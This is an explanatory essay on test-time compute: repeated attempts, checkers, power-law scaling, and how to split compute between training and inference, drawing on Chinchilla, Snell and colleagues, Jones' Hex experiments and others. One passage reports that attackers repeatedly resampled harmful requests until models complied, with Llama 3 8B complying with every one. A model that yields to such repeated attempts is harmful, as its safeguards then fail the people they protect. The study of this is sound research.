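Extra attempts can make a majority vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. For example, a model might face two questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and answer the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. A majority vote among 11 attempts would be right 75% of the time on the first question and 25% on the second. With more attempts, these figures approach 100% and 0%, but their average stays at 50% for any odd number of attempts. A perfect checker, which selects the right answer whenever it appears, would succeed more than 99% of the time on both questions with 11 attempts.

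As the model samples more answers to each question, the benchmark score from majority voting levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. With a perfect checker, the score keeps rising toward the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly.

Real checkers fall between these cases. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is correct with probability p / (p + f × (1 − p)), however many attempts came before. If p and f are both 1%, that is about 50%. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer but don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

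Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, model a judge that scores candidate answers. The task is to predict a number. The system draws k candidate predictions from a bell curve, and the judge gives higher scores to those closer to its own estimate. If that estimate is exactly right and the system always picks the top-scoring candidate, the squared error falls as 1/k², because the nearest of k random points typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/k. If the estimate is badly wrong, more candidates help only up to a finite number, beyond which the selection increasingly reproduces the judge's error. It can then be better to pick at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, than to always take the top one.

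The pair found the same pattern in a small language model solving school mathematics problems. Errors were lowest at an intermediate number of attempts when a weak general-purpose judge was used, but fell almost steadily as attempts increased when a specialised model checked each step. They treat this as qualitative support for the theory and do not claim that its exact formulas describe language models.

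### From exponential gains to a power law

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance across a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, as a *power law* proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to some questions being harder than others.

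Since a question takes about 1/p attempts, those still unsolved after k attempts mostly have a success chance below 1/k. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many questions have a success chance close to zero. If the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and average failure falls at the same rate. More exactly:

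average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k × (density at p) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

C is the constant in the density, and Γ is the gamma function, whose value here depends only on b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this form. The uniform prior is the case b = 1, where average failure is exactly 1 / (k + 1).

They checked the explanation on 128 competition mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia family of open models, and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly put to several commercial and open models. With repeated attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on each item and generally as a power law when averaged across items. For Llama 3 8B, however, the average fell faster than any power law. Attackers had got it to comply with every request within their budget of attempts, so it had no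 group of nearly impossible items to slow the fall in the average.

Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, where b is the exponent. That is twice as many at b = 1 and about ten times as many at b = 0.3. The exponent also affects when to stop, because after a large number k of failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about b/k. For one family of questions with b = 0.3 and an average success chance of 30%, the exact chance is 0.3 / (k + 1). If a solution is worth $100 and each attempt costs $1, it then pays to stop after 29 failures instead of 98. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate b by fitting a curve to single-attempt success rates. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the averages.

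Training can change the exponent. In Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, a solvable model of fine-tuning includes questions that are hard for two reasons. Some have inherently variable answers, which give a tail with a fixed exponent β. Others are hard only because the model has not learned enough, and their exponent γ rises as training reduces its average error. The smaller exponent dominates after many attempts, so the observed one is:

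b = the smaller of β and γ

More training makes each extra attempt more useful until γ passes β. If b rises from 0.3 to 0.6, halving the failure rate takes about three times as many attempts instead of ten times as many. Levi saw b rise and then level off when training a small language model on up to 6,309 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The theory of how to divide spending between training and use builds on this link between training and the value of extra attempts. Levi's formula assumes a perfect checker and a fixed β. However, β might not stay fixed, because a more capable model might also find the inherently hard questions easier.

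### Work that needs serial steps

Parallel attempts cannot always replace a longer chain of thought. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it can do only a limited number of calculations that each depend on the last, however long the problem is. Each thinking token allows more of these sequential steps because the model passes its own output back through the layers.

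William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can simulate any *finite-state machine*, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol, if its number of thinking tokens is proportional to the length of the input. They also proved that if the number of thinking tokens grows as a polynomial in the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Without thinking tokens, it cannot solve some of these problems for inputs of every length, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

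Following shuffled cups is an example. A model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle and use it to work out the next. Attempts too short for this have limited depth, and running a thousand of them in parallel does not make any of them deeper, so they can only guess. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a checker might soon find a correct guess, but 20 cups have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. For such tasks, a budget has to allow each attempt enough length to finish the work before more attempts are worthwhile.

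These theorems concern what some transformer could compute as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give the number of tokens a particular trained model needs for an exam question.

### Independence, difficulty and value

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that the repeated-attempt formula depends almost entirely on the assumptions of independence and perfect selection. For a given question, p is fixed, and fresh samples from one model with the same prompt are independent. But the formula can mislead when a benchmark's average success rate is used as p for every question. If a model always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%. The formula would predict 65% after ten attempts, but the true figure would still be 10%.

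An agent's attempts at a single question are often not independent. An error message from a failed program may make the next attempt more likely to succeed, in which case counting failures would make the agent stop too soon. A mistaken assumption in the agent's notes can make every later attempt less likely to succeed.

The stopping rule also requires a value for the answer and a cost for waiting. Horvitz worked with doctors in intensive care and pathology to put figures on such values, but someone asking a chatbot a question rarely has a figure in mind. In the $100 example, a wrong value does little harm. A user who thinks the solution is worth only $50 stops after 48 failures and loses 32 cents per question on average. Misjudging the difficulty costs more. On the questions with b = 0.3, stopping after 29 failures earns about $60 per question, while continuing to 98, the stopping point under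 the uniform prior, earns about $53.

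## How spending should be divided between training and use, in theory

The stopping rules above apply to a model that has already been trained. A developer who has not yet trained the model can also choose how capable to make it, and a more capable model may need less thinking on each task. Researchers first worked out how to get the best model from a training budget, then included the compute needed to run it, and later let the length of thinking vary too.

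### The best model for a training budget

A budget of 6 × N × D FLOP can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best combination by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They measured each model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted a formula to the results. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues later used, it is:

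loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should increase roughly 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's group used the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

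Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a smaller model also takes less compute to run, but they left this out of their calculation.

### Adding the cost of use

Sardana and colleagues reversed the problem. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least lifetime compute, where D_use is the expected number of tokens in use:

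minimise 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_use

The Chinchilla-style model reaches the chosen loss with the least training compute. Making it slightly smaller and adding enough data to restore the loss barely increases training compute, but inference compute falls in proportion to N. Some shrinking therefore always reduces total compute, and the more the developer expects people to use the model, the smaller it should be.

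In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 5 trillion tokens in use:

| | Least training compute | Least lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.15 | 0.12 |
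| Training FLOP | 2.81 × 10²³ | 3.22 × 10²³ |
| Inference FLOP | 3.00 × 10²³ | 1.64 × 10²³ |
| Total FLOP | 5.81 × 10²³ | 4.86 × 10²³ |

The developer spends 15% more on training and 45% less on inference, which saves 16% overall. If demand doubles to 10 trillion tokens, the best model shrinks to 13.6 billion parameters and the saving rises to 28%. (The model in the first column has 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because the fitted formula favours smaller models than the rule of thumb does.)

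Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to see whether small models keep improving on so much data. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but they tried that ratio only on their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters. When they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated the benefit of extra data at extreme ones. The case for a somewhat smaller model is therefore stronger than the case for a tiny one. The formula's constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, disputed its confidence intervals, which Sardana and colleagues describe as implausibly narrow.

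This calculation assumes a single answer per request, but Roberts and colleagues let the number of attempts vary. They set one budget for training and another for inference on each question, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. On a test of completing passages of text, a model with 37 million parameters and a budget of about 27 attempts got at least one attempt right on 49.9% of items. A Chinchilla-style model with 455 million parameters, whose budget allowed about two attempts, did so on 27.3%. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that such a comparison leaves out the work of finding the right attempt.

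### Thinking length as a choice

A more general model leaves out parameters and tokens. From here on, let T be training compute (not tokens per task, as in earlier formulas), I the inference compute for each task, and Q the number of tasks the model will handle. Suppose that performance depends only on:

log T + a × log I

The constant a measures how much a proportional increase in thinking is worth compared with the same increase in training. If a = 1, ten times more thinking makes up for a tenfold cut in training, and if a = 0.5, it takes a hundred times more. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, puts a between about 0.5 and 1. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) suggests 0.7 as a rule of thumb, which is close to the exchange rate between thinking and training measured in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

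This still works if scores flatten as they approach 100%, because the cheapest combination depends only on which values of T and I give equal performance. Emadi shows that any rescaling of the score that preserves the ranking leaves those combinations unchanged.

The developer wants to reach a given performance at the lowest total cost, T + Q × I. Increasing I by 1% adds 0.01 × Q × I to the cost. It also allows the developer to cut T by about a%, which saves 0.01 × a × T. If the saving is larger than the added cost, the system should think more, and if it is smaller, the system should think less. At the optimum the two are equal:

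Q × I = a × T

Calculus gives the same result. Minimising T + Q × I while holding log T + a × log I constant requires 1 / T = λ and a / I = λ × Q for some constant λ, and dividing the second equation by the first gives Q × I = a × T.

Total inference spending should therefore equal training spending times a. Training's share of the total is 1 / (1 + a), or 59% at a = 0.7. The split doesn't depend on Q, because training benefits every task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states the same condition for a single FLOP, which helps with all the tasks if spent on training but with only one if spent on inference.

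With a = 1, total training compute and total inference compute should be equal. Ege Erdil derived this result in Epoch AI's 2024 *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* after the two appeared to be similar in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one, so annual training and inference compute seemed similar. Erdil's explanation was that a large imbalance wastes compute. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can move to 10 and 10 without changing performance, which cuts the total from 101 to 20.

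The result doesn't require an accurate value of a. If a is really 0.5, a lab with 300 units should put 200 into training and 100 into inference. A lab that split the money equally could have reached the same performance with about 283 units under the best split, so it wastes only 6% of its budget. The best split is more lopsided than ten to one only if a is below 0.1 or above 10. The trade-off also needs to hold only near the lab's actual choice, not over many orders of magnitude.

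### More tasks call for more training

Substituting I = a × T / Q into the performance condition shows how the best plan changes with demand. To keep performance constant:

T grows in proportion to Q^(a / (1 + a))

I falls in proportion to 1 / Q^(1 / (1 + a))

At a = 1, both exponents are one half, so with 100 times as many tasks, the optimal split uses 10 times as much training and a tenth as much thinking per task. At a = 0.7, the optimal split for the same increase in tasks uses 6.7 times as much training and a fifteenth as much thinking per task.

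The round-number model, with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, gives a sense of scale. At 100 million tasks a day for 500 days, it handles 50 billion tasks. The table takes a = 1 and assumes that the developer follows Hoffmann and colleagues in growing N with the square root of training compute:

| Tasks | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per task | Tokens per task | Total FLOP per task |
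|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 38,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,200 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 38 | 4.8 × 10¹³ |

Tokens per task change faster than compute per task because a larger model uses more compute for each token. In the last row, 38 tokens are too few for most answers, however good the model, so the formula no longer holds there.

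All three rows have the same performance but different total budgets. If the developer's budget is fixed, a hundredfold increase in demand leaves T unchanged and cuts I to a hundredth of its previous value, so performance drops.

Compute per task can also rise because the tasks have become larger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this from spending more compute on the same task. If an agent takes on a job that users previously broke into ten requests, Q falls to a tenth. If I rises tenfold, Q × I stays the same, and no compute has moved from training to inference.

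### A single task

With Q = 1 and a = 1, the formula allocates as much compute to the single task as to the whole training run. To match the round-number model's performance in the middle row of the table, a developer would use about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and the same amount for the task. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 670 million parameters, which would write 40 billion tokens on its one task. No known method lets a model this small make up for a more than 200,000-fold cut in training compute by thinking longer.

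The formula holds only over the range in which one kind of compute can replace the other. In a table of techniques that Epoch AI reproduces, this range is widest for repeated attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check, where a millionfold increase in inference makes up for a thousandfold cut in training. When answers are hard to check, the limit is about a 28-fold increase in inference, which makes up for a tenfold cut in training. *GATE* includes a limit of this kind. In its example, inference can grow at most a hundredfold, which is worth a tenfold increase in training when a = 0.5.

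With that ceiling, a developer with one task could cut the round-number model's training to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raise inference from 2.4 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The task would still use only one fifty-millionth of the training compute. Once the system reaches the ceiling, the equality between Q × I and a × T no longer applies, and extra performance has to come from training.

The constant a can also vary within the range where substitution works. In Levi's model, training makes repeated attempts more useful, so it is best to train until that effect levels off and only then put more compute into attempts. Halder and Pehlevan find that extra attempts can be a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Relying on thinking instead of training may therefore work poorly for a single very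 hard problem.

In practice, people usually give such problems to models that already serve many other users. The training compute has then already been used, so only the earlier stopping rules apply. Ord notes that a model answering a single question could write trillions of tokens, as many as it read in training, before its total lifetime compute rose appreciably. The additional tokens would not necessarily be useful, however.

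### Training on the results of long thinking

A developer can also have a model think for a long time and use the results to train its successor. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment. The hardware does the same work in both cases, but the costs behave differently. If the model works on R practice problems and spends J FLOP on each, the lifetime total becomes:

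T + R × J + Q × I

R × J doesn't grow when more people use the finished model, so it should be counted with training spending. Its cost per task is R × J / Q, which shrinks as use increases.

Suppose the round-number model writes 30,500 tokens on each of 10 million problems. This takes 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the original training run. Training on only the 500-token answers takes another 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the improved model then uses 1,000 fewer thinking tokens per user task, it saves 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each time. The total savings match the compute used to improve the model after 320 million tasks, or just over three days of use. Even with a hundred attempts per problem, to find better answers, this would take less than a year.

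Ord's example of a system that repeated this process many times is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017:

- A network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a tree search used thousands of these estimates to choose better moves than the network could alone.
- The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way.
- Further training taught the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results, and the improved network then guided the next round of search.

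After 40 days of training, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Training had given the network much of the benefit of long search, even when it chose moves without searching.

Go has a clear winner, so every game gave the network a reliable signal. Ord thinks the same loop could work for language models, most readily in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. He warns, however, that it might stall quickly or need ever larger models. Developers already use part of this method when they train reasoning models on the models' own scored attempts. Because this training also generates tokens, a developer who counts all the tokens generated in its data centres as use will overestimate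 spending on use (Q × I) and underestimate spending on training (T).

### Uncertain demand

The developer has to choose T before knowing Q. Suppose a = 1, demand turns out to be r times the forecast, and the developer keeps the planned amount of thinking per task. Inference then costs r × T, while the cheapest plan for the same performance would have spent √r × T on each side. The actual cost exceeds the minimum by a factor of:

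(1 + r) / (2 × √r)

This factor is 1.25 for a fourfold error, 1.74 for a tenfold error and about 5 for a hundredfold error. Overestimating demand by a given factor wastes the same proportion of spending as underestimating it by that factor. A forecast wrong by a factor of two or three does little harm, but a product that fails or becomes unexpectedly popular can make the original division very wasteful. In May 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

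Demand also depends on the model. Sardana and colleagues assume that equally good models receive the same number of requests whatever their size, but acknowledge that a smaller model may attract more because it answers faster.

A developer choosing between two specific designs only needs to know whether demand will be above or below the break-even point. In an invented example from Emadi, a large model costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per query, while an equally good system that looks up information costs 1,600 to develop and 0.09 per query. The large model has the lower total cost only if it handles more than 68,000 queries.

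### Tasks of unequal value

A single model may handle both casual questions and valuable research problems. Training improves the model on both, but the developer can set the amount of thinking for each task. Ord imagines using a thousand times the normal amount of thinking on a deep mathematics problem and no extra on a question that needs only intuition.

The rule for total spending still holds after this change. Suppose task i gains v_i dollars for each unit of log T + a × log I_i, where T is training compute and I_i is inference compute on task i, both measured in dollars. More thinking on task i is worth its cost until I_i = a × v_i, and more training is worth its cost until T equals the sum of all the v_i. Total inference spending is therefore a × T, as before. If one task accounts for 90% of the total value, it should get 90% of the inference spending.

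If a differs between tasks, inference spending should equal T times the average of a across tasks, weighted by each task's value. A service that mostly looks up facts, for which thinking helps little, should therefore spend a larger share of its money on training than one that mostly proves theorems. A developer that offers both services may do better with two models, but would then have to pay to train both.

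### Failed experiments

T has so far meant one successful training run, but developers also run many smaller experiments, some of which fail. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration. How these experiments change the best split depends on whether a larger final run requires more of them.

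If each unit of compute in the final run requires e units of experiments, the developer's total cost is (1 + e) × T + Q × I, and the best division becomes:

Q × I = a × (1 + e) × T

If the final run uses a quarter of research and development compute, e is 3. At a = 1, inference should then get four times as much compute as the final run, which still only equals the total for research and development. If experiments use the same amount of compute however large the final run is, the original rule stands. Some experimental results will also help with later models, so attributing all the experiments to the current model overstates the compute needed to develop it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) avoids this problem by treating research compute as a separate choice alongside training and inference.

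### Different hardware costs

The rule also assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. If an inference FLOP costs h times as much, the best division satisfies h × Q × I = a × T. The developer should then divide money, rather than FLOP, in the proportions given earlier. At a = 1 and h = 50, inference should get half the money, which buys one fiftieth as many operations as training gets.

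Sardana and colleagues made a similar correction to their own calculation. They assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and writing tokens uses only 1%, a gap partly offset by cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic for inference. For the quality and demand in their earlier example, the cheapest model then had 8.6 billion parameters instead of 16.4 billion and was trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. Choosing this model cut the estimated cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. However, it has 1,400 training tokens per parameter, which is in the range where the loss formula overestimates the benefit of more data, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

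The value of h changes as hardware and software improve. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. If this means that an inference FLOP has become cheaper relative to a training FLOP, developers should use more inference compute for each unit of training compute, even though the best division of spending stays the same. This requires being able to move capacity between the two uses. A company whose chips suit only inference may do best to use their spare capacity for longer thinking, even if it would have bought different hardware had it known its needs in advance.

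## Experiments that trade training against thinking

The best division of spending depends on the exponent a, which determines how much extra thinking makes up for less training. If a model with 10^x times less training compute needs 10^y times more inference compute to perform equally well, then:

a = x / y

To measure the trade-off directly, researchers have to train many models with different amounts of compute and test each with several thinking budgets. This is extremely expensive for large language models, and the first thorough measurement used a board game.

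### Search and training in board games

Search raised the rating of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, from 3,055 to 5,185. A 400-point gap on the Elo scale means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player, so a 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1. But two ratings for one trained network don't give an exchange rate between training and search. More training of that network wouldn't have replaced the search because, as Ord explains, the program had reached a plateau where the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search.

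Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied both training and inference compute in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a more general version of DeepMind's method, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million games between them.

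During training, every search covered 64 positions, or "nodes". Jones then tested snapshots from the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player of the same strength needed about one-fifteenth as much search compute, until the search reached a single node. That gives a = 1 / log₁₀(15), or 0.85.

Several features of Hex made such a complete sweep possible:

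- The largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as the round-number model uses in one 500-step agent run. All the training together took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.
- The winner of each game is obvious, so software can grade millions of games.
- An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones could therefore measure how far each network was from the best possible play.

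A small game also limits the range of the result. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4.1 million FLOP per node for one of the networks, so even a 512-node search took only about 2 billion FLOP. At Jones's exchange rate, a 512-fold increase in search replaces about a 200-fold increase in training. The experiment gives no evidence about larger substitutions, and neither kind of compute can improve play much once it is nearly perfect.

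Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. Jones settled on the explanation that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. The number of tasks, Q, appears in the theory of how to divide compute for the same reason.

It's less clear how far Jones's exchange rate between training and inference compute applies to other games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between training compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but this confirms only the part of Jones's result that concerns training.

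### A small language model against one 14 times larger

The best-known comparison for language models is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. Snell and colleagues gave a small Google model, PaLM 2-S*, extra inference compute and compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer. They tested both on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset.

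The small model used its extra compute in two ways. In one, it generated many full or partial solutions, and a second model scored each step to pick the best. In the other, researchers fine-tuned the small model to revise its own answers, and a checker or a vote chose among the versions. Choosing among versions mattered because the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising.

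Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty according to how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Easy problems benefited most from revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Tree search helped on fairly hard problems but reduced accuracy on easy ones as the budget grew, because it found flawed solutions that the scoring model rated highly, some with repetitive, empty steps and others only one or two steps long. No search method made much progress on the hardest level. Choosing the best method for each level matched or beat simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute.

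To compare the two models fairly, the group gave them the same total compute over their lifetimes. Let X be the small model's training compute, Y its inference compute with one answer per question, and M = 14 the ratio of the models' sizes. Both models read the same amount of training text, so the larger one uses M times as much compute for training and for each answer. If the small model may use k times its normal inference compute, the totals match when:

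X + k × Y = M × (X + Y)

k = M + (M − 1) × X / Y

The allowance k therefore depends on how heavily people use the model. Snell and colleagues measured usage as R, the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. They doubled the usual inference estimate to include the checker, so X / Y is 6 / (4 × R), or 1.5 / R.

| R | Inference allowed for the small model (k) | Value of a at which the models tie |
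|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 times normal | 0.9 |
| 0.40 | 63 times normal | 1.8 |
| 11 | 16 times normal | 22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Since the larger model uses 14 times the small one's normal inference compute, the small model gets k / 14 times as much inference compute per question as the larger one, with 1/14 of the training compute. The models tie if a = log 14 / log(k / 14). Thinking is a better substitute for training than this value implies if the small model wins, and a worse one if it loses.

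With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems. With heavy use, its compute allowance shrank to barely more than the larger model's inference compute, and the larger model usually did better. Using compute for revisions instead of a larger model had a relative effect ranging from a 27.8% gain to a 37.2% loss, depending on difficulty and use. For comparison, the round-number model would have an R of 1.25 if it wrote 100 million 500-token answers a day for 500 days.

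No single exponent fits these results. On easy problems, the small model with revisions beat the larger model even at R = 11, which would require a > 22. On the hardest problems, extra search helped so little that a must be close to zero. Some of the advantage on easy problems may come from training the small model, but not the larger one, to revise.

Other choices in the design also favour the small model. The larger model had 14 times the parameters but no extra training text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would have split the additional compute between parameters and text. The comparison used the correct answers to set difficulty levels, but a real system would have to estimate those levels. The group also did not count the compute for 2,048 attempts per problem, far more than any budget it compared. Two later groups did reproduce the main findings with open models, one of them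 on harder mathematics.

### What has changed since

Snell's doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about the trade-off two years after the original experiment. Its ratios are 0.16, 0.79 and 22 because its formula leaves out the checker, but the allowances are nearly identical. Snell acknowledges that reinforcement learning has since taught models to write long chains of thought, which is a highly effective way to use inference compute. The comparison with the 14-times-larger model does not include this kind of training, so its exact break-even points probably don't apply to current reasoning models.

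Snell also identifies two drawbacks that a FLOP count leaves out. Users have to wait while a model thinks, and a model that treats every request separately may repeat the same reasoning many times. One remedy is *sleep-time compute*, in which the model studies a document or program before anyone asks about it and writes down conclusions that may be useful later. In tests with school mathematics problems split into a description and a question, this let GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reach similar accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived.

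With ten questions about each description, the average cost per question fell by up to 2.5 times, assuming tokens cost ten times as much when a user is waiting. With only one question the method was less attractive, and at large thinking budgets the ordinary approach did slightly better. Sleep-time compute resembles training because its cost is spread over many later tasks, but only tasks about the same material benefit. The simple division of spending between T and Q × I does not include a term for sleep-time compute.

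### Fitting size, data and attempts together

Snell and colleagues took their two models as given. Roberts and colleagues asked which model a developer should train in the first place if it will make several attempts at each question. They used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the usual loss formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

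N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before, and the group fitted the constants to the data. The "loss" now measures how unlikely the model is to get at least one attempt right, instead of the error in predicting text.

The developer has a training budget C and an inference budget I for each token of the answer. Spending both in full gives D = C / (6 × N) and k = I / (2 × N). Substituting these into the formula leaves only N to choose:

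loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6 × N / C)^β + G × (2 × N / I)^γ

The first term containing N falls as the model grows, and the second rises because the same training compute covers less text for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum balances these two terms. The last term also rises with N, because a larger model can make fewer attempts. The best model must therefore be smaller than theirs and trained on more text.

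In the earlier example of completing passages, the training budget was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The winning model had 37 million parameters, so it was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to 85 models with more ordinary ratios of training text to model size, then predicting the results of 21 that they had trained on far more text. The average error was 2.8%. A second method, which models how the chance of success varies from question to question, had an error of 8.4% and recommended even smaller models. Both methods were used to forecast results for training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiment. Because both somewhat overestimated performance, these forecasts are much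 less certain than the direction of the effect.

Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, and this could have removed the advantage, since models that have read unusually large amounts of text are harder to fine-tune. The group therefore fine-tuned all the models on three sets of school-level questions. The table shows how often at least one attempt was right, with the best heavily trained small model first and the best Chinchilla-style model second:

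| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on questions and answers | Fine-tuned on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1.2% and 0.22% | 56.1% and 29.0% | 66.8% and 57.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% and 0.3% | 2.8% and 0.45% | 2.6% and 0.38% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% and 0.07% | 5.6% and 1.5% | 8.2% and 3.4% |

The small models kept their lead, though the best ratio of training text to parameters became somewhat less extreme. SciQ is the most informative of the three, because most of the other scores are too low to matter in practice. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers is very different from the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show that small models would keep their advantage after such training.

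The two models in each comparison had equal training budgets and equal inference budgets. The scores therefore don't provide an exchange rate between training and inference, but the formula implies one. At the best model size, a is the benefit of a small proportional increase in I divided by the benefit of the same proportional increase in C:

a = (γ × G / k^γ) / (β × B / D^β)

The value of a depends on both budgets. It falls as the number of attempts grows, because further attempts help less, and rises as the amount of training text grows, because further training helps less. A constant a is therefore at best an approximation over a limited range. The formula also assumes that a perfect checker picks out any correct attempt, and a would be lower with a worse checker.

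### Estimates from existing models

Estimating the exchange rate from models that other people have already trained takes much less compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson did this in 2023 by surveying individual techniques and estimating the largest amounts of training and inference compute that a developer could exchange with each. Epoch AI reproduces these ranges in the earlier table, and each pair of ranges gives a value of a.

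Villalobos and Atkinson's survey came out before reasoning models. It included chain of thought but had no estimate of how much training compute the technique could replace. Its figures for other techniques are averages over each technique's whole range, and the trade-off can vary within that range. For example, making a model smaller and training it for longer takes little extra training compute at first, as Sardana and colleagues also found, but much more towards the end of the range.

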